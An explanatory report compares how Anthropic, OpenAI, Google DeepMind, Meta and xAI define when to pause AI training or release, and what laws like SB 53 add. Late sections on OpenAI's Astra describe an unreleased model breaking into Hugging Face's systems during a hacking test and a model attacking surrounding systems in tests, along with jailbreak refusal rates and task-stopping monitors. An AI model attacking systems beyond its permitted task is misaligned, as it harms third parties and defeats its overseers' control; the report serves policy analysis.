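| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, monitor its own development work, test its models' alignment, and publish reports | Make an argument that also covers state-backed attackers, malicious staff and the model's own goals |

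For the two more dangerous abilities, Anthropic's plan mostly lists work it will do, while the industry recommendation describes a result. The company could complete all of that work and still be unable to argue that its model was safe. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own.

Two kinds of document are meant to keep Anthropic under pressure. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals with dates, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments" but which it will grade itself against. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the dangers of Anthropic's current models and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify those dangers. Anthropic must acknowledge a significant risk even if other developers' models are just as dangerous.

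One of the Roadmap's goals was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat the combined efforts of the outside hackers Anthropic pays through its bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this in October 2026, almost three months early, and compared its automated system with the programme's findings. Such a goal is useful because someone can check the outcome, but it is not a stop-rule, since missing it would not have stopped a model.

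The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead, then inform the board and the trust. But if what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that Anthropic's own models add relatively little danger, given the risks that other developers create anyway.

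This is the strongest check in the new policy because the trust can refuse its approval, not just give an opinion. It works somewhat like a waiver with two named approvers and a published explanation. But its strength depends largely on what counts as a "major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy, is also one of the two people who would otherwise make the decision. If those two justified the same model by its benefits to medicine rather than by comparison with rivals, they would not need the extra approval.

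### When competitors' behaviour requires a delay

Part of the old promise remains in an appendix on competitors, which describes three scenarios. The last row of the table adds the case that the appendix leaves out.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
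| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Anthropic is level with or behind its competitors, and at least one of them is careless | No delay required |

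A leading developer's duty to delay may not last long. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that no other developer was close. Even with such evidence, its duty would end once it lost its lead, whether or not it had made the model safe.

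The rule on safe competitors has a different weakness. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals each have a highly capable model, and only one of the rivals can show that its model is safe. Because Anthropic has no lead and not all its competitors are safe, it may continue even without a strong safety argument of its own. If the rival that couldn't show its model was safe then left the market, Anthropic would have to match the other rival on safety before continuing, even though the danger from its own model hadn't changed.

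The omitted case is probably also the most dangerous, since several companies would have powerful models and at least one would lack good safeguards. A company would feel the most pressure to continue in this case, yet the 2023 policy would have required it to stop if its own safeguards were inadequate.

Version 3.0 also moved the burden of proof. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was safely below a threshold. Now it has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, including about models they have not released. The company concedes that it will often not know which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

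### How the trigger changed

Both rules that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, a model met this description if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that the wording could be clearer, and on 2 April 2026 Anthropic revised it in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the revised test, a model qualified if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubled and the doubling plausibly came largely from automated research.

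In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before and make their methods three times as efficient, so the effective scale of their models grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, they would fit two such years into one, and effective scale would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July, made the test harder to meet. Suppose other improvements had slowed down, so that effective scale would now grow by a factor of only 3 a year without help from AI, but still grows by a factor of 9 with it. Since 9 is 3 × 3, AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would otherwise have been. That might well have met the April definition, but it would not meet the July one, because the overall pace has stayed constant. Anthropic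 explains in the changelog that it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build ever more capable successors.

That is a sensible thing to measure, but the new definition took effect only a week before 15 July, the date as of which Anthropic's next Risk Report assessed its models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97, just short of 2, from figures in the private version of the Risk Report. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

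Anthropic soon said it had met the threshold, even under the harder test. In a securities filing of 10 November, which Zinner quotes, it based this judgment on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold by itself.

This determination could make the competitor rules apply, since the rule for leaders covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". But the filing does not identify the future models or give a timeline for them, and Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". The policy still requires no delay if Anthropic thinks that rivals are close behind and lack strong safeguards.

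The other revisions of 2026 mostly changed who sees and checks the reports:

- Version 3.1 (April) added a statement that Anthropic may pause in situations the appendix does not cover.
- Version 3.2 (also April) let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and gave it approval over the choice of reviewers.
- Version 3.3 (May) revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and the rules for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports.
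- Version 3.4 (July) required Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from a public report. It also reduced the number of staff entitled to a fully unredacted copy, from all employees with regular clearance to at least 200.

The powers given to the trust are an improvement, because executives no longer have the final say over who reviews their work. Anthropic's new statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer changes less, because any company is free to do that. Version 3.4 was still the newest when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page, on 2 December.

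### The argument that a pause could raise the total risk

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that preventing catastrophe is a collective action problem, because the risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Stopping might therefore not make the world safer, even though the company's own models would be.

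This would be true only if the pause increased the rival's risk by more than it removed. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a careful developer's work carries a 1% chance of catastrophe over some period and a careless rival's carries 4%, for a total of about 5% if both continue. If the careful developer pauses, its 1% disappears, but the rival may become more dangerous. It might, for instance, win the careful company's customers and feel less pressure to match its safeguards. The pause still reduces the total if the rival's risk rises to 4.5%, but increases it if the rival's risk rises to 6%.

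Anthropic has not published an estimate of this effect, and a pause could also have the opposite effect. Anthropic's chief executive acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that a leading company can pull others towards better practice, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". If Anthropic's progress makes its rivals hurry, a pause would slow them down too. The effect also depends on the length of the pause. A company that stops for two months can keep most of its influence, but one that waits several years for a safeguard probably cannot.

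Anthropic gave three more specific reasons in February. First, its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly and shifted their focus to competitiveness. Third, a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards at the higher levels. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

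The last reason is the most persuasive. If a safeguard is impossible, a promise to wait for it could become a promise to stop permanently. Changing the rule openly was more honest than the alternative Anthropic describes, which was to define the higher levels so loosely that it would easily comply. Anthropic says that would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Anthropic could instead have kept the pause as its default and let the board and the trust waive it for a particular model, for a fixed period and with published reasons. That would have covered cases where safeguards were impossible or rivals were careless, while still requiring someone to justify going ahead each time. The approval required for marginal risk arguments comes close to this, but it applies only when the executives rely on such an argument.

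Ambiguous test results are a weaker reason for removing the pause. Anthropic says it handled unclear results by introducing the safeguards as a precaution. The uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments, but it did not prevent Anthropic from following its own rule.

### Whether the promise was binding

Critics say that people at Anthropic had presented the pause as binding. The published wording supported that impression. As late as May 2025, Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, 2025) "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, it acknowledged that the earlier commitment had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

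In Anthropic's defence, it had always called the policy voluntary and expected to revise it, and the document said that the board could change it. But people usually understand a promise to stop to mean that the company will stop even when doing so is against its interests. Anthropic also wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others moved ahead, had "not yet arisen", which means it removed the promise before facing that situation.

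The removal came up again in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement declaring that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. The Center's newsletter *AISN #86* (2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

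That number shows how widely the criticism had spread, but it doesn't measure how many people object to the new pause rules, because the statement combines several complaints. Someone could also agree that Anthropic is unsafe and still think that it takes more precautions than its competitors.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, less than two weeks after the statement, Amodei announced in his essay that Anthropic was moving the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company would use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

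Amodei also called for a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a developer could use a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Nolan presents the proposal as an attempt to address some of the critics' concerns about recursive self-improvement. But Amodei called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not take the lead and that developers can build AI safely.

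One of Amodei's proposals for new laws closely resembles the promise Anthropic had removed. He wants governments to block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This is consistent with the collective-action argument, because a law would bind careless competitors too. It also means that Anthropic still considers the 2023 rule a good one, provided everyone has to follow it.

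In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States does not have that long a lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the US is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. Anthropic treats the lack of collective action as a reason not to promise a pause, whereas Lifland would use a pause to bring it about.

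The delay is good evidence that Anthropic can still stop without a rule that forces it to, but weaker evidence that it will stop when stopping matters most. Anthropic chose the date and length of the delay, and it has not said what result in January would justify a further one, which a stop-rule would have specified in advance.

Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Rumours circulated that weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The confirmation makes Amodei's account harder for outsiders to assess, but it does not show that the discovery caused the delay.

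### How far commercial pressure explains the change

Anthropic itself based its argument on competitive pressure, saying that it would lose influence if it stopped while others continued. It also said that it had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but warned that this might not remain true at higher levels. In version 3.0 it wrote that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

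The claim that Anthropic removed the promise for commercial reasons is an inference. None of the three reasons Anthropic gave was about revenue or investors, and no public document shows a sales team, customer or shareholder asking for the change. In the New Mexico case against Meta, by contrast, internal messages show who rejected stricter rules.

The inference rests mostly on incentives and timing. A developer that promises to stop training may have to let its competitors overtake it, and investors would dislike that. Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record. Anthropic published the rewrite on the day Pete Hegseth gave Amodei an ultimatum over military use, but the promise to pause was not part of that dispute. A complete rewrite must also have taken longer than a few days.

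Some evidence suggests otherwise. Anthropic kept its two military limits that week despite the threat to its business, and Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Investors also seem not to have minded the November delay, since the shares closed 15.9% higher on the day he announced it. But a one-day rise can have many causes, and the six-week delay was much shorter than the open-ended pause that the old policy could have required.

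The most likely explanation is that Anthropic believed its argument about careless rivals and also had a lot to gain from it. An argument that lets a company keep building its main product deserves more scrutiny than one that would cost it money, but Anthropic has not published the estimate outsiders would need to check it.

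## When other developers' safety frameworks require a stop

Other developers besides Anthropic have promised to stop. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies pledged to set thresholds for intolerable risks and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep a risk below its threshold (quoted in The Star, *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit*, 2024). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta later published frameworks that make this pledge more specific but add conditions to it. Of the three, only OpenAI is publicly known to have paused work on a model that approached its strictest threshold.

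### The Seoul commitments

The original signatories to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework and to release details of its thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

The pledge covers development as well as release, so its wording is as strict as Anthropic's 2023 promise. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them, so a company that sets its threshold very high may never have to stop. The commitments also contain no penalty for breaking them.

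Not every signatory published a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which predates the 2026 revisions, lists twelve published policies, ten of them from the original 16 signatories. The other six original signatories are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

### What triggers a stop, and who decides

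The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026).

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | A model reaches a "Critical" ability before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | A model reaches a critical capability level and Google does not consider the remaining risk acceptable | A model would substantially contribute to a catastrophe and lacks validated safeguards |
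| Operative words | "halt further development" | Acceptable "for further development or deployment, if" conditions are met | "would deploy or develop the model when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated" |
| What stops | Training and release | Mainly release, though poor security could also stop development | Training and release |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a person they designate | An internal governance function | The Chief AI Officer, supported by the Director of Alignment and Risk |
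| Who can overrule | The board | Not specified in the rules on accepting risk | The board has oversight, but no stated power to reverse a decision |
| Rivals' models | May justify weaker safeguards, under three conditions | Count when Google judges the remaining risk | Serve as a "reference class" for comparison |

OpenAI has the plainest stop-rule. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release. At the higher "Critical" level, it also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

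One of OpenAI's conditions for rating a model Critical in self-improvement could take effect late. A model meets the threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it has cut the time for a generational improvement to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for example to four weeks, for several months. At that speed, OpenAI could train about three new generations in three months before the second condition was met. The first condition is meant to give an earlier warning, but "superhuman" is harder to measure than elapsed time.

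OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends what to do. The chief executive can reject its advice or decide without it, and under the framework the group cannot "filibuster". Changes to the framework follow the same procedure, so the chief executive, who decides whether to stop, can also approve a change to the rule unless the board intervenes.

Google's rules set out when a model is acceptable but don't specify when the company must halt. Google requires safeguards against dangerous misuse, such as help with a cyberattack, only before external release, so it can keep training the model and using it internally without them. It also requires security against theft of the model for further development, but it may meet this condition by matching the security of similar models or by judging that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

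Meta has removed its clearest wording about stopping. Meta wrote in the earlier version of its framework that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development" and apply a set of listed measures. The 2026 version of that sentence keeps the measures but omits the promise to stop. The introduction still makes development conditional on working safeguards, so the limit remains, but it is now easier to read narrowly.

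xAI's Risk Management Framework relies more on numbers. In the version of August 2025, xAI set as a condition for release that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also had to lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. Outsiders can check such limits more easily than a phrase like "acceptable risk", but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. The limits applied to release, not training.

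### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its framework in April 2025. It applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical abilities and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its own requirements for that type of ability, but only if it:

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
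- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Such a clause can reasonably be defended. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to attack a power grid, strict filters on OpenAI's model prevent less harm but still block legitimate security work. Because OpenAI must announce the change, the clause is also closer to a logged waiver than to a quiet reinterpretation.

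The weakness is that the least careful developer sets the minimum. Suppose a rival blocks half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI blocks 99%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective, so only its own judgement about overall risk would prevent a large reduction. Small increases in risk also add up. If five developers each weakened their safeguards enough to raise total risk by 2%, each could call its own effect insignificant, but together they would raise it by about 10%.

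Rivals' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce this publicly. OpenAI could therefore reach a similar result without formally lowering any requirement, by concluding that its safeguards are sufficient given the risk other companies' models already pose.

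Google takes rivals into account less formally. It reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It does not promise to announce when this reasoning affects a decision, or to stay safer than the other developer. Google also warns that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. Anthropic's 2026 policy differs from both because whether the company has to delay at all depends on rivals' behaviour.

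Many people inside these companies see competition as an obstacle to stopping. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another in September. The endorsements are not binding, but they make it harder for a company to argue that its rivals would never slow down.

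### What the law adds

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. Before then, a developer that broke its own framework risked only its reputation. The law also bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

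SB 53 does not specify when a company must stop. A developer can change its framework, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes it riskier for a developer to leave a strict promise in its framework than a vague one. Meta dropped the words "we will stop development" three months after SB 53 took effect. Nothing public connects the two events, but a company worried about penalties would have reason to make such an edit.

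New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on published safety protocols and incident reporting. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have created a legal stop-rule by barring the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after an agreement that brought it closer to California's approach.

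The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to a legal duty to stop. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define acceptable levels of systemic risk and to proceed with development, release or use only if a model stays within them. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act still requires Meta to assess and reduce systemic risks. Unlike the bans in Article 5 of the Act, the code lets each developer define what is acceptable.

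In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its obligations under SB 53 and the EU code. It said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation and included practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". If the new document is the one that OpenAI must legally follow, promises that appear only in the *Preparedness Framework*, possibly including the instruction to halt, may be harder to enforce in court.

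### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its safety framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had treated as High for cybersecurity. The group argued that this classification required safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions) and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

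OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had shown such autonomy.

Both sides can cite the framework's text. Its list of requirements for High cyber models includes safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear beside the list, in the description of the risk. The watchdog's reading is more natural, because a requirement normally applies as written. OpenAI can answer that a safeguard is pointless if the risk it addresses is absent.

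No public ruling has settled the complaint, but the complaint shows how ambiguous wording can become a legal question under SB 53. Whether OpenAI owes a penalty could now depend on an ambiguity that once concerned only its staff.

### The pause in work on Astra

OpenAI's stricter rule faced its first test in August 2026. During a test of hacking ability, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within weeks, a different model, Astra, did so well in cyber evaluations that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level.

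On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls. On 18 August, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks) for the latest models intended for release. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

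OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) formally rated Astra Critical, and OpenAI said the same day that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch two days later.

OpenAI's pause is the best public evidence that a framework has delayed a model, although almost all of that evidence comes from OpenAI itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the pause from the company's disclosures and a press briefing. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It did not say when it had originally planned to release Astra, so the length of the delay is unknown.

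It is also unclear how much the stop-rule contributed to the pause. OpenAI explicitly linked the 7 August announcement to its framework, but later described the two-week pause mainly as a response to the Hugging Face breach. That breach might have led to a pause even without a threshold.

OpenAI never completely stopped work on Astra. Some training continued under stricter controls, which the framework arguably permits. The instruction to halt applies until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, and the company was specifying them throughout August. Because OpenAI announced the Critical rating and said the safeguards were sufficient at the same time, it never publicly declared a period when the model was Critical and lacked them. A developer could reach this position honestly by starting work on safeguards early, but it could also avoid a halt by delaying the formal rating until it was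 ready to proceed.

OpenAI published some test results to support its decision. In tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to attack surrounding systems, while the older model did so 56% of the time without its usual safeguards. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities and added monitoring that can stop a task.

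These are large improvements, but the framework gives no number to compare them with. A refusal rate of 91.5% means that roughly one jailbreak test in 12 got past the model's own refusals, before any other safeguard acted. An earlier critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the 2025 text "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had promised "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently reducing a risk. The Astra decision supports the criticism because outsiders can see that the safeguards improved but not whether they met the framework's requirements.

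OpenAI also reached the Critical level before it had finished revising the rule. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became that capable. It was still working on new rules for training on 28 September 2026, more than three weeks after Astra's release. On the same day, it announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The burden of proof would then fall on the team that wants to continue, and a missing or unconvincing safety argument would be enough to stop the training.
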